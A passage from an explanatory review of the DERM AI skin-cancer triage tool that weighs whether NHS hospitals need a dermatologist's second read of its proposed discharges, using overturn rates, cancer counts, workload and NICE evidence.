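For other patients, hospitals can choose to have a dermatologist check the cases DERM proposes to discharge, which is called a second read. Thomas and colleagues report how often the second reader overturned a proposed discharge and how many cancers the hospital then found.

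| DERM version and hospital | Proposed discharges | Overturned | Cancers among those overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, Birmingham | 1,393 | 502 (36%) | 11 |
| Older, West Suffolk | 168 | 81 (48%) | 1 |
| Newer, Birmingham | 1,486 | 588 (40%) | 0 |
| Newer, West Suffolk | 297 | 146 (49%) | 0 |

NICE summarises these rates as 40% to 50%. The rates show that the readers did not simply approve DERM's decisions, but not that DERM was wrong that often. Hospital dermatologists later discharged 476 of the 1,317 patients whom the second readers had kept on the pathway, and only 12 of the 1,317 had cancer.

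Thomas and colleagues conclude that hospitals can safely drop the second read. The newer version's results support this conclusion, with no known cancers among 1,783 proposed discharges. Anderson and colleagues reply that many diagnoses may have been missing. Between the two versions, the recorded cancer rate fell from 15.9% to 8.0% at Birmingham and from 15.5% to 9.6% in West Suffolk, and a software update cannot affect how many patients have cancer. Thomas and colleagues attribute the drop to pending biopsy results and accept that more missed cancers may emerge, so the absence of known cancers is encouraging but provisional.

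An independent group that reviewed the evidence for NICE estimated that a second read could raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. With 45 cancers among the assessed lesions, that would prevent one or two missed cancers per 1,000 referrals. The benefit could be very large for a patient with melanoma.

The main burden of a second read is dermatologists' time. Without it, they would review between 482 and 703 of the 1,000 lesions. With it, a dermatologist reviews all 1,000, and the hospital then reviews the overturned cases again. At overturn rates of 40% to 50%, that makes about 1,120 to 1,260 reviews, compared with about 1,000 if dermatologists assessed every photograph from the start. The company can supply the second reader at £17 per case, which moves some of the work out of the hospital but does not reduce it.

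The second read took place within 48 hours at the two hospitals, a short delay compared with the 28-day target. Other patients may face a longer delay because dermatologists are scarce. According to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, 120,000 people did not have cancer diagnosed or ruled out within 28 days in 2023/24, out of more than 650,000 urgent referrals. Each unnecessary review uses dermatologists' time that could go to someone in that queue or to someone with severe psoriasis on the routine list.

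Discharging more people automatically does not necessarily shorten the routine queue. A "benign" result does not identify the patient's condition, and clinical experts told NICE that patients with other skin conditions may move from the urgent queue to the routine one. A dermatologist who saw them the first time could have diagnosed the condition and advised on treatment.

NHS England suggests that each hospital start with a second read and stop once it is confident in how the service works. Patients with black or brown skin are the exception, and should have a second read throughout the three years. This seems a reasonable compromise, because a hospital has the least evidence about its own staff, cameras and patients when it first starts using the service. The same argument applies to a new version of the software.

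A hospital could check a random sample of discharges, but the sample would have to be large. In the example of 1,000 lesions, between 0.26% and 0.45% of discharged lesions are cancers. By the 3/n rule, the hospital would need about 1,150 discharges with no cancers to rule out a rate above 0.26%, and it would have to follow those patients long enough to confirm that they had none.
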